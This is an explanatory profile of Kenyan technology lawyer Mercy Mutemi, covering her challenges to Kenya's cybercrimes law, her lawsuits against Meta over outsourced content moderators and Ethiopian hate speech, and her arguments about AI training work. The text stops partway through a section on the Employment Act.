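# Mercy Mutemi: the career of a Kenyan technology and human rights lawyer

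## How did Mercy Mutemi become a lawyer, and why digital rights?

Mercy Mutemi is a Kenyan lawyer in Nairobi. She founded the law firm Nzili & Sumbi Advocates and, by 2026, also led an organisation called The Oversight Lab. Her best-known cases are against Meta, which owns Facebook. She represents content moderators, who check whether posts break a platform's rules, and Ethiopian victims of online incitement. The first of these cases dates from 2022. By then she was already suing the Kenyan government over digital rights, which include free expression, privacy and access to information as they apply to the internet and other technology.

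### Law school and a firm at 25

After earning a law degree, a Kenyan graduate must complete professional training at the Kenya School of Law, sit bar examinations and do a pupillage, a period of work under an experienced lawyer. The Chief Justice then admits the candidate as an Advocate of the High Court of Kenya, which allows them to practise law and appear in the country's courts.

Mutemi studied law at the University of Nairobi. She left wanting to be a litigator and run her own practice, according to the university's *UoN Women in the Top 40 Under 40* (2023). "I did not know how I would achieve either of those things," she recalled, and she did not yet know what she would specialise in.

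Mutemi told Business Daily, a Nairobi newspaper, in October 2026 that she had started her own firm at 25. Senior lawyers warned her that it would fail and said that, as a young woman, she should wait. She called starting the firm the biggest risk she had taken.

The university's profile gives Mutemi's age as 33 in February 2023, so she probably opened her firm, at 25, between early 2014 and early 2016. Her year of admission as an advocate does not appear in that profile, in the Ford Foundation's *Mercy Mutemi* or in the speaker biography for the Berlin technology conference re:publica (2024). Presumably she had qualified by the time she opened a firm of advocates, which would put her admission no later than early 2016.

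The university described Mutemi as a partner in Nzili & Sumbi in 2023, re:publica described her as its managing partner a year later, and Business Daily described her as its founder in 2026. The firm has offices in Nairobi and in Mwingi, a town east of the capital, and some of its work is unrelated to technology. According to re:publica, Mutemi brought a petition from the Mwingi office against the forcible vaccination of children without their parents' consent. She has also defended Kenyan and international media houses in lawsuits over investigative reports.

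### The turn to technology

Mutemi came to her specialism partly by accident. According to the university's profile, she took a course in the law and economics of social media platforms out of curiosity, and it caught her interest. The profile does not specify when or where she took it.

Mutemi may also have a master's degree in internet governance, the study of who sets the rules of the internet and how, but this is unconfirmed. In June 2025 she was guest host of *Outsourced But Not Out Of Mind*, an episode of Ctrl-Alt-Speech, a weekly podcast about online speech. According to the automatic transcript, she said that before the Meta cases she had "mastered already in internet governance". She could have meant that she had a master's degree or simply that she knew the field well. The transcript is also unreliable, as it garbles other passages, including the name of her own firm. No master's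 degree appears in the biographies from the university, the Ford Foundation and re:publica, or in *Mercy Mutemi, Nzili and Sumbi Associates*, published by Foxglove, a legal campaign group that works with her on one of the Meta cases.

Mutemi explained why she chose digital rights in an interview during the pandemic for *Digital Rights Advocates*, a series by Media Defence, which supports legal work for journalists and bloggers. She argued that the internet had changed every kind of interaction, but that many Kenyans missed out on the benefits because of "ill-advised government policies". This inequality motivated her. She also believed that the state was reluctant to accept digital rights as human rights, so speech and privacy were fiercely protected offline but much less so online. Kenyan courts had decided few digital rights cases, and people who sued often lost, so she thought new legislation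 would be needed alongside lawsuits.

About five years later, on the podcast, she also complained that discussions of free speech and universal access were "very Americanized" and fit poorly in a place where, by her account, more than half the population was still offline.

Few Kenyan lawyers had this expertise when Mutemi was starting out. *Promoting Best Practice Among Activists for More Effective Collaboration in Digital Rights* (2019), a case study by the African internet policy organisation CIPESA, describes a gap in lawyers' understanding of technology. The Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE), a membership body for people who publish online, tried to narrow that gap by training lawyers in digital rights in October and December 2017. CIPESA does not list the attendees, so it is unknown whether Mutemi was one of them. She did attend at least two of Media Defence's "litigation surgeries",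 where lawyers work on strategy for digital rights cases and learn how courts elsewhere have handled them.

### Suing the government

Most of this early work consisted of constitutional petitions, in which a petitioner asks a Kenyan court to find that someone has violated rights in the 2010 Constitution. The High Court hears these petitions, and in Nairobi it has a Constitutional and Human Rights Division for them. Disputes between workers and employers go to a separate court of equal rank, the Employment and Labour Relations Court. The losing side in either court can go to the Court of Appeal, and some cases then go to the Supreme Court.

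In the Media Defence interview Mutemi listed four laws or programmes that she had challenged:

- the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018
- the National Integrated Identity Management System, a government scheme to register people by their biometric data, better known as Huduma Namba
- the Device Management System, a plan for monitoring mobile phones, which she attacked as a breach of privacy
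- the excise duty on internet access.

Foxglove adds cases against financial surveillance, without naming any.

Mutemi's part in the identity and phone-monitoring cases is hard to measure. The re:publica biography says she was "involved" in both but does not identify her clients. It credits the litigation with producing clear judicial guidelines for biometric and surveillance systems. Speaker biographies tend to make such claims, but this one has some basis for the identity scheme. The main judgment there is *Nubian Rights Forum v Attorney General* (2020), one of the privacy cases in CFF's *Digital Space Case Digest* (2023). The High Court let the government continue registration on condition that it first put a proper legal framework in place. Several organisations and their lawyers shared that result.

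### The cybercrimes case

Mutemi's role is much better documented in BAKE's challenge to the cybercrimes law. President Uhuru Kenyatta signed the act on 16 May 2018, and it was due to take effect on 30 May. BAKE quickly challenged 26 sections in a High Court petition against the Attorney General, the Speaker of the National Assembly, the head of the police and the Director of Public Prosecutions. On 29 May, Justice Chacha Mwita suspended all 26 until the court could decide the case.

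The case then moved slowly. CIPESA counted three judges and at least 15 court appearances by the end of 2019. Mutemi was arguing it by October 2019, when she opened for BAKE before Justice James Makau, according to Urbwise's *Ruling on Kenya Cyber Crimes Law Petition to be Made in 2020* (2019).

Sections 22 and 23, which made it a crime to publish false information, drew the most attention. Article 33 of the Constitution protects free expression, except for propaganda for war, incitement to violence, hate speech and advocacy of hatred. Because falsehood is not among these exceptions, BAKE argued that the Constitution does not make truth a condition of the right to speak, and that Parliament could not add that condition. BAKE also pointed out that the High Court had already struck down two comparable offences, one under an older communications law, in 2016, and criminal defamation, in 2017.

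Justice Makau rejected the whole petition on 20 February 2020 in the High Court of Kenya case *The Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE) v The Honourable Attorney General*. He started from the presumption that a statute is constitutional until a challenger proves otherwise. He accepted that the offences limited free expression, but reasoned that information moves so fast online that a court must weigh the effect on the public as well as on the speaker, and that the state may step in where speech harms other people's rights. He also found enough safeguards in the act's investigation powers. For example, police need a court order to intercept the content of messages as people send them, and the order lasts at most nine months unless a court extends it.

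Nzili & Sumbi drafted the appeal. BAKE's *Memorandum of Appeal* (2020) lists 42 grounds, and much of it concerns the burden of proof. The firm argued that Article 24 of the Constitution requires the state to justify any limit on a right, including by showing that no milder measure would work. Justice Makau had instead faulted BAKE for failing to show that the limit was excessive, which, if the firm was right, put the burden on the wrong party.

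The firm also argued that several of the new offences would catch innocent users, whom attackers often manipulate into passing on harmful material, because the act did not properly require a guilty mind. It objected on privacy grounds that police could obtain traffic data, the record of a communication as opposed to its content, without going to a judge. Justice Makau had thought this reasonable. The firm answered that traffic data can be more revealing than the subscriber details a phone company holds.

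The Court of Appeal did not hear the case until 17 September 2025. It then missed its own date for judgment, 27 February 2026, without telling the parties, as BAKE complained in its *Update on the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act Case* (2026). On 6 March, three judges struck down sections 22 and 23, which BAKE's *Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act Court Of Appeal judgment summary* (2026) says "failed the test of constitutional clarity". The judges described the two offences as "akin to unguided missiles", according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kenya court strikes down ‘fake news’ sections of cyber law* (2026).

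After almost eight years, BAKE had won on two sections out of 26, both important. In BAKE's *Court of Appeal declares Section 22 23 of Cybercrimes Act as unconstitutional* (2026), Mutemi said the authorities had used them "time and time again" against journalists, bloggers and ordinary critics, and she urged prosecutors to discharge everyone still facing those charges. But the court left in place the cyber harassment offence and the investigation powers, which Mutemi believes the state uses for mass surveillance. She called the ruling a "limited win" in The Standard's *Rights groups applaud Court of Appeals decision on cybercrime law* and raised the possibility of going to the Supreme Court over the rest.

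The state also went to the Supreme Court. The Director of Public Prosecutions filed an appeal dated 13 April 2026, arguing that the decision had left a legal vacuum around false and harmful publications. The Speaker of the National Assembly missed the deadline for a notice of appeal by about ten days and asked for more time. On 17 July, five judges gave the Speaker another seven days in the Supreme Court of Kenya's *The Speaker, National Assembly v The Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE)* (2026). The journalists' union, the Law Society of Kenya and ARTICLE 19, a free expression group, opposed the request, but BAKE did not appear at that stage. As of July 2026, the victory over the "fake news" offences could therefore still be reversed. By then the court was also preparing to hear a petition against the act's interception powers, according to Dawan Africa's *High Court blocks government's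 powers to shutdown websites in Kenya*, though it is not clear that BAKE brought it.

A separate case produced similar headlines that month. The High Court struck down a website-blocking power that Parliament had added to the act in 2025. The ruling did not decide anything about sections 22 and 23. ARTICLE 19 welcomed the result in *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya's Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026).

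### Internet access as a right

According to Foxglove's undated biography, Mutemi considers her most important work to be her attempt to have the courts declare internet access a basic right. The biography says the case is before the Court of Appeal. It probably grew out of the excise duty challenge, in which she told Media Defence she was asking for a declaration that the internet enables other human rights, so the state should promote access to it and not make it unaffordable through taxes. Her 2024 re:publica biography gives a more practical argument, that Kenyans increasingly need the internet to reach government services and a win could lower its cost. None of these accounts names the case or the opposing parties, so its result is difficult to trace.

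At least one specialist is sceptical of the tax argument. Limpitlaw compared several East African countries in *Human rights impacts of taxing popular internet services* and concluded that Kenya's higher duty on internet data did not violate international human rights standards.

The High Court has since answered the broader question in a case brought by other petitioners, the legal aid organisation Kituo Cha Sheria and Geoffrey Mwangi. According to The Kenyan Wall Street, Mwangi had to pay strangers to use the online land registry for him so that he could defend his property. HapaKenya's *Kenyan High Court rules that internet access is not a fundamental human* (2025) reports that the petitioners wanted the government to guarantee universal connectivity and keep a manual alternative for every digital public service. Justice Lawrence Mugambi dismissed the petition in October 2025. He held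 that the internet is a medium through which people exercise their existing rights, and that the Constitution protects it as such but does not create a right to it. According to Nation's *Should access to the internet be declared a fundamental human right?*, he found that an absolute declaration would be indefensible.

That is bad news for Mutemi's case, though perhaps less bad than it looks. Justice Mugambi accepted something close to the premise she had put to Media Defence, that other rights depend on the internet, but rejected the conclusion that this creates a right of access. His ruling does not bind the Court of Appeal, which could still draw that conclusion if Mutemi's case, or another like it, reaches it.

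## How did Mutemi come to sue Meta, and what have the courts decided?

Mutemi had spent several years suing the Kenyan government over internet policy before she sued Meta. Her first client against the company, Daniel Motaung, reached her through what she called "an accidental meet". Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, had told his story to TIME magazine. Mutemi recalled on Ctrl-Alt-Speech that the article led him to lawyers in the UK, who then looked for a lawyer in Kenya.

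She did not name the UK lawyers, but they were probably from Foxglove, a British group. In *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Nothias describes Foxglove as supporting Nzili & Sumbi in all three Meta cases, but does not explain how the two divide the work. The Kenyan firm argues the cases in court. Foxglove publicises the rulings, and its director, Martha Dark, speaks to the press about them.

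All three cases arose from one content moderation operation in Nairobi. The outsourcing company Sama began moderating Facebook content there in March 2019, with staff from several African countries. Meta had hired Sama's parent company, which passed the work to Sama in Kenya, so on paper the moderators worked for Sama and had no contract with Meta. Much of the litigation is about whether that arrangement protects Meta.

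### Daniel Motaung's case

Motaung signed his contract with Sama in February 2019, for 60,000 Kenyan shillings a month, then about $600. His petition is dated 9 May 2022, according to the 2023 court decision *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another*, published online by Kenya Law, the country's official law reporter. He brought it in the Employment and Labour Relations Court against Sama and two Meta companies, the American parent and an Irish subsidiary.

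He alleges human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and violations of moderators' privacy and dignity. He also says he lost his job for trying to form a union, according to The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*. The trafficking claim appears to be based on how moderators were recruited. Mutemi says people moved to Kenya for vaguely described "digital jobs" without knowing that they would be moderating Facebook, or that the work could harm their mental health. Nothias describes the main demand as the kind of psychological support that Facebook gives its employees in other countries.

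A month after Motaung filed, lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked the court to stop him from talking to the press, arguing that publicity could prejudice the case. About 80 nonprofit organisations publicly supported him. Sama later said it had told its staff to send media inquiries to its own office because the court had ordered the parties not to discuss the matter in the press.

### The moderators who lost their jobs

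On 10 January 2023 Sama told its Facebook moderators that it was giving up content moderation and cutting all of their jobs. About 260 people were due to leave at the end of March. In March Mutemi went back to the labour court on behalf of 43 of them, led by Kiana Monique Arendse, a 24-year-old South African. They sued Sama, the same two Meta companies and Majorel, the outsourcing company taking over the Facebook work. The group later grew to about 185.

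Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) reproduces much of the evidence. Mahlet Yilma Lemma was living in Ethiopia in 2019 when she applied to be an Amharic-speaking call centre agent in Nairobi. Her offer letter called the job content moderation, but she said nobody had explained what that was, and she found out in training, after she had moved. She said she had to review 500 to 1,000 items a day in 60 seconds or less each, watching only the first and last 15 seconds of a video. A psychiatrist diagnosed her with insomnia related to her working hours and recommended day shifts.

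Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan reviewed footage from the Tigray war, including mutilated bodies and people burning alive. She remembered standing up and screaming, without meaning to, when she first saw a killing on live video. Her team leader sent her to a counsellor. She said that most of Sama's counsellors could only nod and listen, that the medical insurance barely covered real treatment, and that a non-disclosure agreement kept her from talking about the work at home.

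Sama disputed nearly all of this. It said that it had shown recruits samples of the content and assessed their resilience before they started, and that they were free to turn the job down. According to Sama, moderators could blur images, mute videos or view them in black and white. It said they had scheduled sessions with accredited counsellors every two weeks and could ask for more at any hour. It also said their insurance covered mental health treatment up to a million shillings for inpatients and 50,000 for outpatients. Sama denied pressing anyone to finish an item in 60 seconds or causing anyone's illness.

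The two sides also disagreed about why the jobs ended. Mutemi says it is "very clear" that the dismissals were retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit. Her clients pointed out that Facebook still needed moderators, and alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. Lemma applied to Majorel but did not get a job.

Sama replied that it had made a business decision to concentrate on labelling images for AI. It said that Meta was the only client of its moderation business and that it had abolished every moderator's position, so it could not have singled anyone out. It also said it had held four consultation meetings and offered severance pay and flights home. Meta said that it did not employ the moderators, had no influence over Sama's redundancies and was free to choose its contractors. It added that nobody had produced evidence of retaliation. Majorel dismissed the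 allegations as rumour and said that it alone decided whom to hire.

On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya sided with the moderators. He found that the Meta companies were the moderators' "primary and principal employers" and that Sama was Meta's agent. He reasoned that the jobs were not redundant because Meta still had moderation work to give out. He also thought Sama had been inconsistent about whether it had given up the work or Meta had withdrawn it. That seriously weakens the companies' explanation, but he did not rely on a finding of retaliation to stop the dismissals.

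He suspended the redundancies and extended contracts that were about to expire. He ordered Meta and Sama to replace "wellness counselling" with proper medical and psychiatric care and to protect migrant moderators from deportation. He also barred Meta and Majorel from rejecting applicants because they had worked through Sama.

In an interim ruling, Justice Ongaya had to decide only whether the moderators had a prima facie case, one that looked strong enough to justify protecting them until trial. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), however, announced that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer" and called the ruling, as far as the group knew, the first of its kind in the world. Kenya Law notes that another court has since reviewed the ruling, and Mutemi said in June 2025 that the courts had yet to determine whether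 Facebook was the moderators' employer.

In August 2023 the parties agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former Chief Justice, with 21 days to settle. The talks failed that October. "The respondents were buying time and not being genuine," Mutemi said, according to Nothias. The moderators then asked the labour court to hold Meta in contempt, but the court refused in December. Dark told Reuters that the June ruling was still the most important one, according to DW's *Kenya*.

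### The Ethiopian petition

Mutemi's other case from 2022 concerns the posts themselves. That December two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, joined with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that works to defend the Constitution, to petition the High Court against Meta. Nzili & Sumbi acts for the two men, and the institute has its own lawyer.

Meareg's father, Meareg Amare, was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. During the Tigray war, a viral Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which was fighting the government. Other users called him a "snake". On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first such post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Tekle, who was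 in Kenya researching the conflict for Amnesty International, was falsely accused on Facebook of working for the TPLF. He says he cannot safely go home.

The petitioners argue that Meta failed to remove such posts and that its algorithm recommended hateful and inciting material to users. They also say that Meta profited from this material and gave users in Africa less protection than those elsewhere. In their view, this breached several constitutional rights, including the rights to life, dignity and equality.

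Mutemi connects this to the labour cases. Moderators in Nairobi were handling the Ethiopian posts, and she says too few of them spoke the right languages and they had too little time. She also says Facebook's rules did not treat comparing people to animals as a warning sign, although such language had preceded earlier genocides. Meta has said publicly that it invests heavily in moderation and works with local partners. According to Gathimba, some of its Ethiopian partners complained that it was complacent when they reported dangerous posts.

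The petitioners want Meta to stop promoting hateful content and to hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages and context. They are asking for a restitution fund for victims. In CIVICUS's *The Algorithm Increases Harmful Content's Reach* (2025), Mutemi also called for a clear way to escalate complaints about posts that violate human rights, and for algorithms that reflect the risks facing different African communities.

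Sources disagree about the size of that fund:

- Nothias puts it at 1.6 billion, without giving a currency.
- CIVICUS values the lawsuit at $2.4 billion, and allAfrica's *Kenya* gives the same figure for the fund alone.
- The headline of The Standard's *Facebook's Ethiopia Sh250b hate speech case puts Big Tech under test* values the case at 250 billion shillings, which was roughly $1.9 billion at 2025 exchange rates.

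However, Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that the 185 moderators are seeking $1.6 billion. The High Court's long summary of the Ethiopian petition does not mention a sum, so none of these figures is certain.

### Can a Kenyan court try Meta?

Most of the argument so far has been about jurisdiction, a court's legal power to hear a case against a particular party. In all three cases, Meta argues that it is a foreign company with no office or business operations in Kenya, and that the Kenyan Constitution does not apply beyond the country's borders. The claimants reply that the work was done in Nairobi, so Kenyan courts can examine it.

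Motaung's case was the first to test this. His lawyers argued that Meta sold advertising and paid taxes in Kenya, and that it had assigned and supervised his work there. Meta said he had no contract with it and had not served it properly. In Kenya, a claimant needs the court's permission to serve papers on a defendant abroad. Motaung's lawyers had instead served a law firm that said it acted for Meta.

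In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case because its relationship with Sama was a matter for evidence. According to Kenya Law's *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023), he said that on the face of it Meta was not a party to Motaung's employment contract, and that Motaung had failed to prove that Meta carried on business in Kenya in the way company law requires. He was "not satisfied" that his court had jurisdiction over Meta yet, but he gave Motaung a chance to serve it correctly. Nothias presents the ruling as a victory for the argument that Meta has extensive operations in Kenya and was a party to the contract, but the win was much narrower. In January 2024, Justice Gakeri granted permission to serve the two Meta companies in the United States and Ireland.

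The labour court had meanwhile rejected Meta's objection in the moderators' case in April 2023. Meta took both cases to the Court of Appeal, where it repeated that it had no operations in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. It also argued that Motaung could not claim on behalf of people he had not named. On 20 September 2024, Justices Daniel Musinga, Asike Makhandia and John Mativo ruled against Meta. They held that the labour court had acted properly and within its jurisdiction when it intervened pending a full decision, according to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*.

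The Ethiopian case was harder because the killing happened in another country. Meta argued that Meareg and Tekle were Ethiopians who had opened their Facebook accounts in Ethiopia and were complaining about events there. It said it had no staff or infrastructure in Kenya and that its contractor had stopped moderating there in March 2023. It also argued that a Kenyan court could not in practice change Facebook's algorithm.

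Meta also tried to have the case treated as a contract dispute. Under the doctrine of constitutional avoidance, courts sometimes decline to decide a constitutional question when they can settle a dispute on another basis. Facebook users accept terms of service that send disputes to California courts, so Meta said the petitioners should have sued there.

Mutemi's firm answered that the decisions to leave the posts up were made in Nairobi, where Facebook still had its moderation centre when the petitioners filed. It added that the algorithm served hateful posts to people in Kenya and that Meta earned advertising money there. The firm also argued that the petitioners were not alleging a breach of the terms of service, that contract law could not give them the remedies they wanted, and that the Constitution lets any person, Kenyan or not, go to the High Court over a violation of rights. Amnesty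 International's *Kenya* (2024) lists further links to the country, including Tekle's residence there. Amnesty is one of seven organisations that joined the case as interested parties.

The firm also told the High Court that the labour court had "conclusively held" that Meta had employees in Kenya. This overstated Justice Ongaya's ruling, which was provisional.

On 3 April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi let the petition go ahead. He explained in Kenya Law's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025) that courts strike out a case only when it is plainly hopeless, and that the parties disagreed about the facts behind Meta's objection. He also held that the doctrine of constitutional avoidance did not remove his jurisdiction, and that the High Court could consider what moderators in Kenya had done or failed to do, even if the effects on human rights were felt elsewhere.

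He then sent the petition to the Chief Justice, who must appoint a bench of at least three judges. Meta had supported this step but withdrew its support after changing lawyers. The bench is to consider how far platforms are responsible when their use of AI leads to rights violations, and whether Meta's algorithms deliberately discriminate between regions. It must also consider the court's jurisdiction over digital decisions made in one country that affect people in another.

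Mutemi has described jurisdiction as settled. This is fair for the Court of Appeal's decision, subject to any further appeal, but less so for the Ethiopian case, where a version of the question is going to the new bench. She also told CIVICUS that Kenyan courts had used constitutional rights to "pierce" the immunity that technology companies enjoy elsewhere, referring to laws such as Section 230 in the United States, which shields platforms from many lawsuits over what users post. Justice Mugambi did not address that kind of immunity in his reasons, and he left the extent of a platform's responsibility to the bench.

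None of these jurisdiction rulings decides whether Meta is liable. The claimants still have to prove that Meta violated their rights and, in the labour cases, that it was legally responsible for people Sama had hired.

### Still waiting for trial

The labour court has combined Motaung's case with that of the 185 moderators. In June 2025 Mutemi expected the cases to go to trial, though she said Meta wanted to take the jurisdiction question to the Supreme Court. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the labour court postponed a ruling in February 2026, which again delayed progress towards trial. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the moderators' supporters were still calling for compensation that November.

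Straight after the April 2025 ruling in the Ethiopian case, Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International USA. The case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026, where Meta was to oppose the petitioners' request to add new evidence. By early December, almost four years after Meareg and Tekle filed their petition, the court did not appear to have published a decision on that request.

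## What does Mutemi argue about AI work, and what is The Oversight Lab?

Two of Mutemi's three cases against Meta concern people who moderated Facebook, but her public argument about labour covers everyone in Kenya who does this kind of work for technology companies. In April 2026 she told Radio Generation, a Kenyan station, that AI depends on exploitation at every stage, from raw materials to data and labour. According to Owuor's *Mutemi* (2026), she objects to how companies organise AI training work, not to Kenyans doing it. She has made this case in interviews, in an opinion article, in Parliament and through The Oversight Lab, which is unrelated to Meta's Oversight Board.

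### Moderators as AI trainers

Mutemi said on Radio Generation that "a content moderator is essentially an AI training worker," an idea she had explained a year earlier on Ctrl-Alt-Speech. Facebook's rules had many layers of sub-rules at the time, and moderators had to match each post to a specific one. Their decision determined whether the post stayed up and gave Meta a labelled example from which an algorithm could learn to recognise similar posts. Data labelling, which means tagging text, images or video for an AI system to learn from, produces the same kind of example.

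This is plausible, since platforms commonly train their filters on past human decisions, but "essentially" probably goes too far. Mutemi also says that moderators clean up Facebook so that Meta can keep selling advertising, and Meta would need this work even if no algorithm learned from it. Sama treated the two kinds of work as separate businesses when it stopped moderation in 2023 to focus on labelling.

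The comparison holds up better for harm. In early 2026 the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa and the Swedish newspapers Göteborgs-Posten and Svenska Dagbladet reported that Sama's labellers in Nairobi were reviewing footage from the built-in cameras of Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. Workers described seeing bathroom visits, intimate moments, violence and bank card details, according to BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC* (2026). This evidence on conditions is among the more independent because it did not come from the parties to Mutemi's lawsuits. It suggests that labellers can also face disturbing material, but does not show how often.

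### Who is responsible?

Mutemi also argues that outsourcing separates the company that benefits from the people who get hurt. On the podcast she said that Meta and Sama's parent company made the important decisions in San Francisco, and that Meta controlled the moderation system. An Ethiopian former moderator described the same split in Tech Policy Press, saying that Sama supplied the desks and computers but all the work was for Meta.

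The arrangement is common. The African Content Moderators Union and Personaldata.io, a Swiss nonprofit, have mapped the flow of data and knowledge from 39 African countries through subcontractors to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. Most of the subcontractors are in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The maps cover far more than Sama, though the union is not neutral.

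Mutemi made the argument in an opinion article for Al Jazeera on 1 April 2025. The podcast's host recalled her describing Africans as "digital cannon fodder" in a war on harmful content that Meta had never really committed to fighting. According to *How Lawsuits In Kenya Seek to Hold Meta Accountable* (Barrett, 2025), she wrote that the Nairobi operation had left "a trail of human rights violations" and that the moderators now relied on the courts to work out who had employed them.

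Barrett, a researcher at New York University, largely agrees with Mutemi. He argues that outsourcing saves Meta a great deal of money and encourages its executives to treat moderation as someone else's problem, and he wants social media companies to bring the work in-house. He is not a complete outsider, since he let Mutemi submit one of his earlier reports to the Kenyan court. He also points to an American case in which Meta agreed to pay content reviewers even though they worked for outside vendors. A California judge approved that $85 million settlement in 2021. It covered more than 10,000 reviewers and included money for mental health treatment, though Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

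Meta has responded to complaints about Kenya by saying that it requires its partners to provide industry-leading conditions, according to a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline. Sama has told the labour court that it provided counselling and medical insurance. A reasonable general objection to Mutemi's argument is that a business does not normally become the employer of everyone who works for its suppliers. Her answer depends on showing how much control Meta had, which the labour court has not yet decided.

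There is less evidence about pay. Mutemi calls it low, and Barrett says outsourced moderators earn relatively modest wages, but neither compares these wages with pay for similar jobs in Nairobi.

Mutemi is also sceptical of Meta's newer approach to moderation. In January 2025 the company said it would adopt Community Notes, a system in which users add corrections or context to posts. Mutemi thinks this changes who does the moderation but doesn't end it. She also thinks it may make Meta more money by keeping users on the platform longer, though she admitted she did not know whether the statistics supported this. She doubts that a polarised society can reach agreement by arguing. She has seen Kenyans use the notes on X to campaign against the government, and although she sympathises with the cause, she fears that a repressive government could use them the same way.

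### Recruiting people who cannot refuse

Mutemi believes recruiters deliberately look for people too poor to turn the work down. She told Radio Generation that when companies say they target people from poor backgrounds, they mean people "so desperate they can be subjected to any working conditions". She said the companies treat Kenyan workers as replaceable because they can always recruit more from the slums.

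The industry describes this more favorably as "impact sourcing", a phrase in Sama's full corporate name that means deliberately giving outsourced work to disadvantaged people so that they can earn a steady income. A poor person may well be better off with such a job, even an unpleasant one. Companies also choose Kenya for its many English speakers and established outsourcing sector, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan rights group wants Meta's smart glasses footage investigated*. And Sama recruited moderators from several other African countries, so local poverty cannot be the whole explanation.

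Mutemi has a stronger argument when she says that companies misled recruits. If people did not know what the job was, they could not weigh the pay against the risk. She mentioned one worker who took an administrative job and ended up reviewing harmful content. Sonia Kgomo, an organiser with African Tech Workers Rising, has told a similar story about an advertisement for administrative work. According to the Pulitzer Center, Kgomo also said she was denied leave for nearly eighteen months and dismissed after organising. Sama says it showed recruits samples of the content before they started.

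### "Silicon Savannah" and the case for jobs

"Silicon Savannah" is a name for Kenya's technology industry that became common during the country's mobile money boom. Mutemi dislikes it. In her view, the supposed capital of African technology has become "the capital city of abuse". She said on the podcast that the government seems to want Kenya to be the "backbone" of Silicon Valley, helping American firms succeed at Kenya's expense. The government has promised a million digital jobs through outsourcing, but she says these turn out to be content moderation or algorithm training.

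Mutemi credits Kenya with good internet connections and online government services, but she wants it to make more technology of its own. In a statement to the Ford Foundation, she called for technology that allows African innovations to "compete on a global stage" and is not built on "the broken backs and minds of African youth". She has said less about where young Kenyans would find work in the meantime, which is the government's main concern.

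Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate Majority Leader, argues that Kenya must change its laws to attract investors and compete for technology jobs. President William Ruto told a town hall meeting in Nairobi that Sama had asked for his protection after workers sued it, and that it had planned to move to Uganda (Mutura, 2025, *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*). A parliamentary leader confirmed that technology companies had also threatened to withdraw their investments unless Parliament acted, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

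These threats are believable because outsourcing contracts can move between countries fairly easily. But if Kenya attracts the work by weakening protection for workers, a neighbour can do the same. Gathimba argues that the government's desire for outsourcing jobs has effectively put it on Meta's side.

### Sama's 2026 layoffs

On 16 April 2026 Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi. Most of them worked on a contract that Meta had ended, which TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* calls a major "content and data annotation contract". Sama said it had tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi, according to Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (2026). Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026) reports that Sama's country lead, Annepeace Alwala, said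 that "client programs evolve" and that this was standard in the industry.

Meta ended the contract less than two months after the reports about the smart glasses, according to a BBC story summarised in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing makes a connection seem likely, but it does not show that Meta was punishing workers for speaking out. Meta's own explanation is unclear, and it could also have been unhappy with how Sama handled private footage or had an unrelated commercial reason.

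In March, Mutemi had warned Meta and Sama that she would take legal action over any retaliation against the workers. But a week after the layoff notices, she gave Radio Generation a broader explanation. She asked why Sama was dismissing about 1,000 people who train AI when the world needed so many of them, and blamed a "poorly structured foundation" for AI work in Kenya. She said companies exploit workers for a short time and dismiss them, and the pattern repeats with the next new technology.

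The layoffs support her complaint about insecurity. For the second time in just over three years, a large group of Sama workers lost their jobs when work for Meta ended, and both times the jobs depended heavily on that one client. Her point about global demand is weaker, because demand elsewhere does not mean Sama had another contract for these workers. The government could also cite the layoffs to show how easily foreign clients can leave.

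### The fight over the Employment Act

Mutemi has also filed a petition asking the National Assembly to amend the Employment Act, according to Foxglove. She wanted better protection for people whose digital work may harm them, and rules that fit the way big technology companies now organise their labour. Foxglove's undated biography does not say when she filed the petition, who the petitioners were or how Parliament responded, so its effect is unclear.

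Parliament has been considering a different change to the same act, which The Oversight Lab opposes. Cheruiyot introduced the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill in November 2024, about two months after the Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya. The two sides describe its Clause 10 very differently:

- Workers who oppose the bill say the clause would make local outsourcing companies solely liable for workers' claims, and so protect the foreign companies that benefit from the work.
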